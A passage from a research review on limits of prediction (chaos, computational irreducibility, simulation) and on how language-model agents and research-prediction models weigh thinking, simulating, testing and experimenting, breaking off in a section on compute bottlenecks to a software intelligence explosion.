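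Vonich and Hakim also ran Pangu-Weather from the 732 adjusted states. Its error fell by at most 21%, on day four, compared with 62% for GraphCast on the same day, and some of its forecasts got worse. Part of the gap has technical causes. For example, GraphCast starts from two states six hours apart, and Pangu-Weather can use only one of them. But much of the adjustment probably compensated for GraphCast's own faults, because correcting mistakes about the atmosphere should have helped Pangu-Weather almost as much.

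That is easier than it sounds in a chaotic model, because a small change to the starting conditions has large effects later. Someone who knows how the weather turned out can look for small changes that produce that outcome.

A follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), kept the starting state fixed and adjusted GraphCast itself, separately for each of 36 start times in 2017. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, compared with 79% for adjusting the starting state. GraphCast has 36.7 million adjustable numbers, but a correction to the model with only 1,536 cut the error at day ten by 71%. If adjusting either the model or the starting state can reproduce the same weather, a good fit can't show which of them was wrong.

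They then adjusted both together, but accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. The new starting states alone then reduced GraphCast's error in predicting pressure patterns by 31%, compared with 79% without this condition. Pangu-Weather's improvement rose from 14% to 21%. A change that compensates for a fault both models share can still meet the condition, so even the 31% may include some compensation.

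Vonich and Hakim originally argued that skill beyond 30 days suggests that small-scale errors only weakly affect large-scale weather, which would undermine Lorenz's argument. In the follow-up they are less sure, because they can't tell meaningful correction from overfitting. Their doubt seems justified. A stronger test would be to find better starting states using only observations available at the time, and then forecast weather that played no part in finding them.

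### Chaos as a ceiling on intelligence

In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force and the position of everything in nature, and so could see the future as clearly as the past. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that chaos makes this impossible for any mind that has to measure the world. Instruments have finite precision, no system is completely isolated, and heat and quantum effects add uncertainty at the smallest scales. A more capable mind could reduce some of this uncertainty, but where errors grow exponentially, how far ahead it could predict would increase only logarithmically with the precision of its measurements.

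A one-line formula shows both the limit on prediction and the main reply to it, which is to predict long-run statistics instead. The formula repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). An error in x doubles at each step on average. Someone who knows the starting number to within a millionth can predict about 20 steps, and someone who knows it a million times more precisely can predict about 40. No realistic precision would be enough to predict step 1,000. But for almost every starting number, the sequence spends about 20.5% of its time above 0.9, and a mathematician can work that out without running the sequence.

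So whether chaos hurts an agent depends on its decision. Someone betting on step 1,000 can do no better than the 20.5% figure, but an insurer covering thousands of such bets needs little else. In weather, an engineer deciding how high to build a flood wall needs to know how often floods occur, not when they will occur. Lorenz (1975) likewise treated climate prediction as predicting statistics instead of individual states.

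Heninger and Johnson accept this reply for relatively simple chaotic systems, but add two exceptions. In some systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably over time. Others can settle into different long-run patterns depending on how they start, so an agent that can't tell which pattern the system is in can't rely on the statistics of any of them. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour inherently unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. But they say the key questions are partly unsolved, including whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic. There is evidence of chaos in single neurons, but it needn't make a person's choices unpredictable.

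The argument gives stronger support for the existence of a limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast than for any particular estimate of that limit. Heninger and Johnson wrote that after about 10 days, weather simulations do worse than guessing from historical averages. But according to work that Vonich and Hakim cite, averaging many forecasts already extends some skill to about 23 days.

### Systems with no shortcut

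Chaos limits how far ahead an agent can predict when it doesn't know the exact starting state. In the 1980s the physicist Stephen Wolfram described a different limit, which applies even to an agent that knows the starting state and the laws perfectly. Astronomers can calculate where a planet on a simple orbit will be in a thousand years without calculating its position at each moment in between. Wolfram called a system *computationally irreducible* if it allows no such shortcut, so that finding its state after n steps takes about as much work as going through all n steps.

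The standard examples of irreducibility are cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Matthew Cook proved that one of the 256 possible rules, rule 110, can carry out any computation that a computer can, so a general shortcut for predicting it would be a shortcut for all computing. Wolfram believes that irreducibility is also common in nature, but this is much harder to establish.

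If a physical system is irreducible, an agent can do no better than simulate every step, and the system itself may well run faster than the simulation. Waiting and watching could then use fewer resources. Unlike with chaos, though, doubling the computing lets the agent simulate twice as many steps ahead in the same time.

Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed in 2004 that an irreducible system can still be predictable in outline. They grouped the cells of a cellular automaton into blocks, kept only a summary of each block, and looked for a simple rule for how the summaries change. They found such a rule for most of the 256 elementary automata, including rule 110.

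For example, under Rule 146, a cell is black at the next step if it and both neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. From a random start, this makes an irregular pattern. We can divide the row into blocks of three cells and call a block "full" if all three are black. Three black cells in a row can come only from five in a row one step earlier, seven two steps earlier and nine three steps earlier. So a block is full after three steps exactly when it and the blocks on both sides were full at the start. We can therefore tell without simulation that a block is full after 3,000 steps only if it began in the middle of 2,001 full blocks.

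This prediction is exact but leaves out almost all the detail. From a random start, the chance that a given block is full after three steps is 1 in 512, so the answer is nearly always "not full", and the rule doesn't distinguish between blocks that aren't full. A coarse prediction is valuable only to an agent whose decision depends on the information it keeps. Weather forecasts can meet this condition because people care about the large pressure systems that learned models predict well.

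### Questions that need no simulation

Davis and Marcus argue in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Automated Reasoning* that simulation is often the wrong tool, even when the subject is physical. Their example is a closed box of objects that is shaken hard. The objects' positions quickly become unpredictable, and each added object makes the simulation harder. But the rule that things in a closed container stay there is enough to answer whether the objects are still in the box.

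The case for reasoning from rules instead of simulating is stronger when information is missing. To confirm by simulation that an eel will stay in a closed fish tank, a program would need a model of how eels swim and would have to try all kinds of movements. If an airline loses a locked suitcase and finds it three days later in another city, nobody can simulate what happened to it, but a shirt packed in it is still there if the suitcase is still locked and intact. The reasoner does have to know when the rule that things stay inside closed containers applies, since a balsa-wood cage won't hold a gorilla.

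Davis and Marcus's most extreme example is a person looking at the North Star who closes their eyes. To predict that the star disappears from view, a brute-force program could follow particles of light from the star to the eyelid. The chance that a given particle reaches a given pupil is about 3 in 10⁴², so the program would almost never produce a useful one. Even if it followed only a particle on the right path, it would need about 4 × 10²¹ steps, because each step must be short enough to detect an eyelid a millimetre thick. (Davis and Marcus give 10²⁰, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) A sensible programmer would skip the empty space and calculate only what happens at the eye, but most of the reasoning is in working out what to skip.

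Simulations can also give false confidence. Suppose you are standing under a scaffold with a tool balanced on its edge, and a program simulates the tool's fall a few hundred times from slightly different positions. It doesn't hit you in any of the runs. Staying is still unsafe because a few hundred runs can easily miss a rare outcome, and this one could kill you, while moving takes almost no effort.

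Davis and Marcus think simulation works best when the task is prediction, the information is complete, the theory is good and the range of scales is modest. Weather forecasting has a good theory, but its information is incomplete and its range of scales is large. It still depends on simulation because no simple rule can predict whether it will rain on a given day. For other problems, knowledge from outside physics can give better predictions than simulation. Davis and Marcus point out that a program guessing where a baseball will cross the plate would do better to rely on how accurately the pitcher usually throws than to calculate the ball's path from error-prone measurements of its speed and angle as it leaves the pitcher's hand.

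## Language-model agents that may think, simulate or act

In the cases so far, people or purpose-built algorithms decided when to simulate and when to act. A language-model agent can make that decision itself. It consists of a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, connected to an environment such as a website, a game or a company's files. At each step the model receives a description or picture of the situation and writes its next action, which other software carries out. It can first write out some reasoning, or try the action in a simulator if one is available. *Test-time compute* is the computing a trained model uses while answering or acting. Researchers usually count it in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

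A language-model agent normally has no formula for the value of a computation and no explicit rule for when to stop. Whether it thinks, simulates or acts depends on its instructions and on tendencies it learned in training, so researchers have to run experiments to find out how well it chooses.

### Choosing between the environment and a copy

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) had agents choose an action at each step and specify whether to apply it in the real environment or in a copy. An action in the copy shows the agent what would have happened and leaves the real environment unchanged. Real and simulated results go into a single record, which the agent reads before its next step.

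The agents had to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole, find their way through rooms, move objects with a robot arm, and push boxes onto marked squares in the puzzle game Sokoban. These "real" environments were all computer programs, so the team could copy them exactly. In one condition the agent could choose whether to use the copy. In a second it wasn't told about the copy, and in a third it had to simulate before acting. The nine models date from 2024 and 2025.

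| Model | Attempts with any simulation | Success, copy hidden | Success, copy optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

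Six of the nine models did worse when they were allowed to simulate. The paper's summary gives the loss as up to 5%, but Llama 4 Maverick lost 8 percentage points. Only the two GPT-5 models improved, by 1 or 2 points. The usage rates imply 684 attempts per model, so chance could easily account for gains that small, though probably not for a loss of 8 points. Requiring models to simulate was even worse, lowering average success on all four tasks.

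Since the copy was exact, bad predictions can't explain these losses. By Good's theorem, free information shouldn't lower an agent's average success if the agent uses it properly. The simulations weren't entirely free, because each simulated action uses up one of a limited number of steps in the procedure that Qian and colleagues print. But the agents also handled the results badly. Some kept simulating and replanning without making progress, and others asked the simulator to confirm a single guess when they should have compared several. Overall, the agents misused about 15% of the predictions, though this figure is rough because the team had GPT-4o sort the cases. Attempts with more simulator calls also succeeded less often, but this doesn't show that the calls did harm, since an agent in difficulty may make more of them.

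The team also tested the models on questions about pictures, such as how objects are arranged in space, with the video-generation model Wan2.1 as the simulator. Five of the nine models used the simulator on fewer than 1% of the questions, and GPT-5 never used it. Using it so rarely may have been sensible, because the generated pictures were sometimes faulty and the two Llama models, which used the simulator on more than a third of the questions, gained at most a point.

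### When nobody can copy the environment

Many real systems are too large or too private to copy. A company's workspace may contain millions of records, and an agent that experiments on the live system could delete something. Developers can instead have a language model predict the result of an action from a summary of the system, but the summary may leave out whatever determines the result.

*Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026) lets the simulator make read-only queries to the live system before it makes a prediction. Suppose a customer's record points to one of ten accounts, the account to one of ten policies, and the policy to one of ten exceptions, and the exception decides whether a refund goes through. A simulator that can use each result to choose its next query needs at most four queries. If it has to choose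 all its queries in advance, there are 1,000 possible paths, and by the paper's formula it needs roughly 900 queries to be right 90% of the time.

Agents tried several plans in simulation and chose one, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 as simulators. Their success rate was on average 40 percentage points higher than with a simulator that worked from a single prompt. On airline customer-service tasks, for example, GPT-5.4 with sixteen candidate plans reached 82% instead of 50%. Each query to the real system is a small experiment, so much of the improvement seems to come from combining simulation with observation.

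Even a simulator that outperforms others may be worse than none. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026) tested an agent built on Gemma 4 26B that saw predictions only selectively. It did better than agents using other prediction methods. It also did better than an agent with no simulator on text-based science tasks, but tied with it or did worse on household tasks.

An approximate simulator also tends to make the chosen plan look too good. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) describes an agent that played a strategy game and used a language model to predict the result of each candidate move. When the other players' moves were unknown, considering more candidates raised the predicted gain from the chosen move but not the actual gain. Choosing the move with the highest prediction can produce this pattern on its own. Suppose every move is really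 worth 0 and the predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-looking of 10 moves then has a predicted value of about 1.5, and the best-looking of 100 has one of about 2.5.

### Thinking longer or looking further

An agent without a simulator still has to divide its effort between thinking and acting. In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) compared the two on WebArena, a set of working imitations of websites, including a shop, a forum and a map service. Their agent used Gemma 3 12B, a small model from 2025, and its success rate rose from 15% to 24% when it wrote out its reasoning before each action.

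They then tried three ways of using more tokens. Asking the agent to check again whenever it declared a task finished, and letting it go on using the site afterwards, raised success to at least 28%. When they made it think again before each action, up to four times, success levelled off at about 26%. Generating several candidate actions at each step and taking the most common one used the most tokens and helped least.

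Shen and colleagues' explanation is that longer thinking only reorganizes information the agent already has. Suppose an agent has to find the cheapest hotel in a town and has opened one listing. It can't deduce the next hotel's price from what it has read. Thinking can help it estimate the price and decide whether the next listing is worth opening, but it has to open the listing to learn the price. In chess, by contrast, an agent could in principle work out the best move from the rules and the board.

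The experiment supports this explanation only in part. It used 62 tasks, and the agent solved only about three more when it checked again. Checking again also makes the agent think again, which may explain some of the gain. In one example, the agent stopped when it saw the right address on the screen, then realized that the task was to change the address. It could have noticed this by rereading its instructions. Too many checks could do harm, because the agent sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

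Shen and colleagues therefore trained the model to use extra steps well. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to reward, and gradually raised the number of steps allowed. Success rose by 8% on WebArena and 9% on WebVoyager, another web benchmark.

### Giving the agent the probabilities

To decide whether a test is worth running, an agent needs to know how likely each result is. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) estimate these probabilities separately and put them in the agent's instructions. They tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, starting with a variant of the Pandora's box problem.

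One of three boxes contains a prize worth 1. The agent can guess a box at any time or check one first, but each check multiplies the final reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the boxes have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of containing the prize. If γ is 0.4, the agent should guess immediately, for an average of 0.5, because it could earn at most 0.4 after one check. If γ is 0.8, it should check the most likely box and, if that is empty, the next most likely. Half the time it finds the prize on the first check and earns 0.8. Otherwise, the second check shows which box contains the prize and it earns 0.64, for an overall average of 0.72.

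The agent made the same choices as the reference strategy in 23% of cases without the probabilities and 94% with them. Its average reward rose from 0.476 to 0.625, compared with 0.649 for the reference strategy. With its reasoning turned off, the agent matched that strategy only 20% of the time even when it had the probabilities. (The paper's rule is to check the likeliest box unless some box has a probability above γ, which is slightly too keen on checking. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 and γ at 0.55, guessing immediately earns 0.5 and checking first earns at most 0.43.)

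The jump from 23% to 94% overstates the improvement in judgement, since no agent could reliably make the right choice without knowing the probabilities. It does show that a small model can do the calculation once it has the probabilities, though in practice the hard part is getting them.

Ding and colleagues' second test used questions about obscure facts, which the agent could answer from memory or after a search that reduced its reward. If a search halves the reward (γ = 0.5) and leads to a correct answer 58% of the time, its expected reward is 0.29, so the agent should search only when its chance of answering correctly from memory is below 29%. The model's stated confidence was a very poor estimate of that chance, differing from its actual accuracy by about 62 percentage points on average. A statistical correction reduced the gap to 3 points, but using the corrected figures raised the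 agent's average reward only from 0.283 to 0.293.

In the third test, the agent had to read a data file of unknown format. It could check one feature of the format at a time or run its code and see whether it worked. A small separate model used a hint in the file's name to estimate probabilities for the format. An agent trained by reinforcement learning without these probabilities always checked a feature first, however large the penalty for checking was compared with the penalty for running the code. With the probabilities, the trained agent adapted to the penalties, but its reward rose only from 0.259 to 0.268.

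### Learning when to plan

Planning too often can make an agent perform worse, even when the computation it takes is ignored. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, write a new plan at fixed intervals while it searched a network of locations or played Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft. Agents that planned at intermediate intervals did better than those that planned before every action or never. In the search task, agents that planned before every action also backtracked the most, apparently because they could change direction with each new plan.

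Paglieri and colleagues express the trade-off as a condition for replanning:

expected value of a new plan − value of continuing with the old one > cost of tokens + cost of delay + cost of instability

The last term covers the harm from switching between imperfect plans. It would be zero for an agent that changed plans only when the new one was better. When simply told to plan only when necessary, the model usually fell back on planning always or never.

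They therefore trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, in two stages. It first imitated 1,024 games in which the larger model had planned at varying intervals, then practised with reinforcement learning, which could include a penalty for each token of planning. The trained model scored 0.387 on Crafter, compared with 0.379 for the untrained 70B model, and wrote 85% fewer tokens. Much of this improvement must come from practice at the game rather than better timing. The planning model also did better than an 8B model that went through the same two stages without plans, which is a fairer comparison. When they skipped the imitation stage, the agent that could plan did worse than the one that couldn't.

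### Measuring what longer reasoning is worth

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PORA*, measure the value of longer reasoning during training. They save the state of a task partway through and continue it in two copies. The next piece of reasoning is limited to typically 128 tokens in one copy and 1,024 in the other. Both copies then follow the same policy until the task ends, and the difference in final quality shows how much the longer reasoning helped.

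PORA also records the total processing in each copy, because longer reasoning now can save work later. For example, an agent that thinks too briefly about conflicting calendar records may make a wrong entry and then need two repairs. PORA's comparison includes all the later steps, unlike the one-step value that the Othello program used, so it estimates the full value of the computation for an agent that follows that policy. Each estimate is noisy because each copy runs only once.

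A small network with at most 4,960 adjustable numbers learns to predict these differences from what the agent has seen so far. When the agent is working on a real task, the network calculates

score = predicted gain in quality + 0.05 × predicted saving in processing − penalty for using scarce budget

and allows long reasoning if the score is at least zero. The penalty is higher when little of the budget is left and many steps are still to come, and falls to zero at the last step. In two of the benchmarks, the agent had 8,192 reasoning tokens for up to twenty steps. If it used all twenty, it could afford long reasoning on only six.

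The main tests used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from 2025, for tasks in everyday apps, and Gemma 4 31B, from 2026, for everything else. The table compares PORA with the same agent given a fixed allowance, either short or long.

| Task | Always short | Always long | PORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, key–value store | 74.2% | 73.5% | 77.4% |
| Memory, vector store | 71.0% | 74.8% | 81.3% |
| Memory, running summary | 79.4% | 83.9% | 81.3% |
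| Programming | 68.3% | 73.0% | 73.8% |
| Retail customer service | 70.0% | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| Mathematics | 91.8% | 95.0% | 95.4% |

PORA did better than constant long reasoning on five of the six tasks, though often by very little. On programming it solved 93 problems, compared with 92 for constant long reasoning, and used about half as many tokens. When Yan and colleagues trained the network on shuffled data, so that it learned nothing about which states benefit from more thought, PORA solved only 83.

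In the reported tests, PORA beat the best existing methods on the memory tasks by 17 to 33 points, but most of that advantage comes from the rest of the agent. With a key–value store, the best rival scored 44.5%, while the agent reached 74.2% with short reasoning alone. Choosing the reasoning allowance added only about 3 points more. That benefit was smaller with other models, and with Phi-4, PORA scored slightly below both fixed allowances. Training also requires a task that the researchers can save and run twice, which rules out many live systems.

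### When a better action is visible inside the model

These remedies give the agent better estimates or better timing, but an agent can also fail to use information it already has. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, looked for this failure inside Qwen2.5 7B and 32B (2024) and GPT-OSS-20B (2025). The agents either shopped on a simulated website or moved through small mazes, where they saw only the neighbouring squares but kept a record of earlier ones.

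The researchers trained a probe, a linear formula that estimates the value of each available action from the numbers inside the network. In the maze, an action's value depended on the agent's resulting distance from the goal, measured on the map seen so far. On the shopping site, they estimated the value by letting the agent continue 40 times from each choice. They then compared the probe's highest-rated action with the one the agent took.

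In the maze, the probe identified the best action but the agent chose a worse one in 34% to 58% of the situations tested, depending on the model. The agent chose the best action and the probe missed it in less than 2%. On the shopping site, only the probe was right in 40% to 44% of situations, and only the agent was right in 8% to 13%. The probe also did well where the agent had to take a detour, so it wasn't just picking the move that pointed towards the goal.

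The probe learned from the correct answers, so its success shows that the information is present in a simple form, but not that the model treats it as the value of an action. Changing the numbers inside the network gives stronger evidence. Luo and colleagues learned how those numbers normally differ when one action is better than another, then added that difference to favour the action the probe scored highest. Success in the maze rose from 14% to 30% for the smallest model and by 6 to 9 percentage points for the others, though part of this gain may have come from software that replaced illegal moves. On the shopping site, the average reward of the 32B model rose from 0.358 to 0.452. Shifting the numbers along the probe's own direction had little consistent effect, so the network activity that reveals an action's value may not be the activity that determines the choice.

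Newer models can also gather information without making good use of it. *AlgoWorlds* (2026) gave agents optimization problems in which they had to use tools to find the relevant facts. Claude Opus 4.8 gathered enough information to determine the best answer in 81.5% of its runs but gave that answer in only 38.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the best answer about 38% of the time.

### Late-2026 models that buy tests

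*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, October 2026) tested how well newer models judge whether information is worth its cost. In each of 324 scenarios, a model works with an unreliable partner and makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a job, check the partner's work or take over. The scenarios specify all the costs and the rules the partner follows, so Chu and Huang could calculate the best choice exactly by working backwards from the last decision.

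GPT-5.6 Sol made all three decisions correctly in 97% of the scenarios. GPT-6 Luna, from a newer series, did so in 75%, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 82% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 62%. Most errors caused fairly small losses. On average, a model's decisions lost 0.2% to 8% of the difference between the best and worst available actions.

The models often bought unnecessary tests. In 32 scenarios the best choice was not to test, but Sonnet 5 paid for a test in 29 of them and Gemini in 26. In 17 of the 32, no available test could have reduced later costs, yet Sonnet 5 bought one in 15. The models often had two partners, one of whom might soon be replaced, and they nearly always tested the one who would stay. That partner's result would stay relevant, but it wasn't worth the price. In one scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced the expected loss by only 0.046.

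Some models also responded to evidence in the right direction but chose too much protection. In one scenario, the best policy was to keep a basic contract if the partner succeeded and switch to a performance-based contract if the partner failed. Gemini and Sonnet 5 chose the performance-based contract after a success and an even more protective one after a failure.

*Explore or Confirm?* (2026) covers a related problem, in which an agent taking noisy measurements has to decide whether to try something new or repeat an earlier measurement. The five models tested, including GPT-6.1 Sol from September 2026, divided their measurements badly between the two. However, they ran with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting, and their instructions didn't mention measurement error or that they could repeat a measurement. The result may therefore be weak evidence of how the same models would do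 with more time to think and a warning about noise.

GPT-5.6 Sol's near-perfect score shows that at least one language model can weigh a test's cost against its benefit when given the rules. When Chu and Huang also gave the models exact probabilities in 24 of the scenarios, much as Ding and colleagues had done for Qwen3-8B, this corrected some errors but introduced new ones.

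## Choosing which AI experiments to run

The agents in the last section used computation to decide what to do in settings such as websites and games. In AI research, the experiment is a computation too. To find out whether a change to a training method works, researchers train a model with the change and test it. The same chips could instead run a language model to predict the result, so predictions and experiments draw on the same computing budget. Demand on that budget is growing because AI systems can now propose and program experiments much faster than the available chips can run them.

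### Predicting which idea will work

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether a language model can tell which of two research ideas will do better. They took pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its safety rules. The model had to predict which method had won on most of the paper's benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and connected it to a program that looks up related papers. They then tested this system on 1,585 other pairs, each with at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended in June 2024.

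The system was right 77% of the time. Without the training on past pairs, GPT-4.1 scored about 51%, and the reasoning models of the time did little better. These scores may reflect some skill, although Wen and colleagues call them random guessing. They asked about each pair twice, with the order swapped, and counted a pair as correct only if both answers were, so independent random guesses would score 25%. Training GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before answering didn't help. That version scored 48%, perhaps because its training examples were the model's own reasoning, which was often poor.

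To compare the system with people, Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers who work on language models. For each of 45 pairs, five researchers who knew the topic made a judgement, taking about nine minutes each. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). Using the best researcher on each topic would have given 27, although picking the best after seeing the results overstates human accuracy. The system's seven-pair lead over the majority vote could be luck, but the experts' score shows how hard the task is.

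A stricter test used 33 pairs from unpublished projects, each consisting of a new idea and an existing method. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each new idea. The system was right on 21 pairs, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in 12.

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (May 2026), Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan got a similar score from a much smaller model. They built 11,488 pairs from public rankings of methods on language benchmarks and trained Qwen3-8B on most of them. It scored 77.1% on the rest. Without this training, GPT-5 scored 57.7%, rising only to 61.1% with a larger reasoning budget.

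Part of the small model's advantage came from having training and test pairs from the same rankings and years, so it wasn't always predicting later results from earlier ones. On newer results from other fields, such as speech synthesis, the same model scored 46%, about the same as GPT-5. On the test pairs from Wen and colleagues, the best version scored 67.5%, well below the 77% their own system achieved.

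Accuracy was also higher when the two ideas' scores were further apart. The small model was right on 71% of pairs whose scores differed by about one standard deviation and on 86% of pairs whose scores differed by about two. This pattern suits a decision-maker, who loses little by picking the worse of two almost equally good ideas.

### Learning from past training runs

A laboratory's everyday problem is deciding which of many small changes to its own system to try, which is quite different from choosing between two published ideas. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, using 2,653 real experiments. The experiments took 171,862 GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one hour of work by an H100, a chip widely used for AI.

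The experiments came from nine research environments, each with a fixed starting system and scoring method. In five, researchers train small language models from scratch, and in a sixth they train a diffusion model to generate text. Two others involve further training in mathematics and programming, and the last involves making a finished model run faster. Each experiment changes the starting system, for example its learning rate or architecture, and the gain is the resulting improvement in the score.

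A *research world model* predicts this gain before anyone runs the experiment. Wang and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 as the model. It read a description of the starting system and the proposed change. In some conditions, it also read records of what earlier experiments had changed and what happened. Nobody trained it for the task, so it learned from the records only by reading them.

They used a rank correlation to measure how well the predicted order of the experiments matched the real order. It is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random order. The table also shows the result for the better of two simple statistical methods that used the same records.

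| Environment | Records supplied | Opus 5, no records | Best simple method | Opus 5 with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model (OLMo3-100M) | 320 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Diffusion language model | 536 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Mathematics training | 180 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Programming training | 34 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Running speed | 457 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

On average, the records raised the correlation for Opus 5 from 0.51 to 0.77. Both general knowledge and local data mattered. The simple methods used the local data without any general knowledge, such as what a learning rate is, and Opus 5 had no local data without the records.

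Wang and colleagues also compared the benefit of data with that of more reasoning. In the OLMo3-100M environment, they raised Opus 5's reasoning effort from its lowest setting to its highest, and the correlation rose from 0.609 to 0.648. With the lowest setting and the records, it was 0.892. They then tested 13 language models. The highest correlation without records was 0.62, and the lowest with records was 0.64.

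Extra reasoning costs far less than running the 320 experiments behind the records, though. At the average GPU time per experiment for that environment, those experiments took about 5,700 GPU-hours, or about $17,000 at the $3 per hour that Wang and colleagues assume. A laboratory that already has the records should use them, but this comparison doesn't show how a laboratory without any should divide its budget between reasoning and experiments.

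### When records from elsewhere mislead

A laboratory starting on a new system has no records for it, but may have many for other systems. Wang and colleagues tested whether those records help by supplying, for each of the five small language models, 244 records from the other four. The average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.73. The improvement was smaller than with local records, and for two models it could have been due to chance.

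Records from other environments can also lead to wrong predictions. One of the simple methods predicts the typical result of the most similar past experiments. One proposed change to a model called Nanochat used a variant of Muon, an optimizer (the rule for adjusting a network's numbers during training). Similar changes had mostly helped in the other environments, so the method predicted an improvement of 0.018 bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In the experiment, the change made the model worse by 0.036 bits per byte.

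The difference was that Nanochat's starting recipe already used Muon. A change that improves one recipe may add nothing to another. Opus 5, which could read the recipe, predicted a loss of 0.035 without any records. Across all the Nanochat experiments, the simple method's correlation was −0.17, worse than a random order, while Opus 5 reached 0.57 without records and 0.71 with them.

The balancing robot's simulator raised a similar problem. Marco and colleagues ran real trials to estimate the simulator's error, but a laboratory that has run no experiments on a new system has no such estimate. It has to work out from the system's description which old results still apply.

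### Picking three experiments out of sixteen

Researchers who can run only a few experiments don't need a full ranking, so Wang and colleagues divided the test experiments into groups of 16 and had each method pick three to run. They measured regret, the gain from the best experiment in the group minus the gain from the best of the three picked.

| Environment | Random picks | Opus 5, no records | Opus 5 with records |
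|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo3-100M (bits per byte) | 0.0132 | 0.0028 | 0.0007 |
| Diffusion (bits per byte) | 0.0109 | 0.0031 | 0.0005 |
| Mathematics (percentage points) | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Programming (percentage points) | 4.16 | 2.20 | 0.83 |
| Running speed (tokens per second) | 4.31 | 3.60 | 2.53 |

Records reduced the regret by 58% on average. Sixteen predictions cost about $6.30, which is 5% of the $127 cost of a typical experiment. Running all 16 experiments would cost about $2,030, while predicting all 16 and running three would cost about $390.

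Some of these improvements are too small to matter much. When Wang and colleagues retrained the unchanged OLMo3-100M model with different random numbers, its score had a standard deviation of 0.0054. Using Opus 5 instead of picking at random improved the score by about twice that much. Adding the records improved it by a further 0.0021, which is less than the score typically changes when the same model is retrained.

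The running-speed results show again that accuracy and decision value can differ. The method based on similar past experiments ranked the whole set much less accurately than Opus 5 with records (0.62 versus 0.88), but it had lower regret (1.62 versus 2.53) because it was better at finding the top few experiments.

In a longer test, 16 new candidates arrived in each of eight rounds, and each method picked three per round. Opus 5 saw the results of its earlier picks before making new ones. When it started with 244 records from the same environment, the best gain it found was 15.8% larger. With 244 records from other environments, the best gain was 11.6% larger. Producing those records had taken ten times as many experiments as the 24 picks in the budget, and the budget didn't count them.

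An experiment that will probably fail can still be worth running, because every result becomes a record that improves later predictions. Always running the experiments with the highest predicted gains may therefore not be the best policy either. The one-step rules in earlier sections also leave out this value. Wang and colleagues leave to future work the question of how to balance immediate gains against knowledge that helps later.

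### A cap on research speed

If AI systems come to do most AI research, thinking will become plentiful, while the number of chips will grow much more slowly. In a hypothetical *software intelligence explosion*, AI systems improve the algorithms behind AI, the improved systems do better research, and progress keeps accelerating without new hardware. One objection is that researchers have to run experiments to find out what works, and experiments need chips.

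Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out a precise version of the objection, which Epoch AI, a research institute, had made earlier, and then argues against it. The objection uses a formula from economics called the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the speed of software progress, K is the computing power available for research, and L is the amount of research thinking done by people or AI. The weight α sets how much computing power matters compared with thinking, and the exponent ρ sets how easily one can replace the other.

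Choose units so that K, L and Y all equal 1 today, and give the two inputs equal weight, so α = 0.5. Now keep K at 1 and let L grow without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards 0, and only the computing term is left:

maximum speed = 0.5^(1/ρ)

For ρ = −0.2, this is 0.5^(−5), or 32, so even an unlimited number of perfect researchers could make progress only 32 times as fast as today. Economists usually describe the same property by the *elasticity of substitution*, 1/(1 − ρ), and progress is capped whenever this elasticity is below 1.

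| ρ | Elasticity | Speed with 1,000 times as much thinking | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|---|
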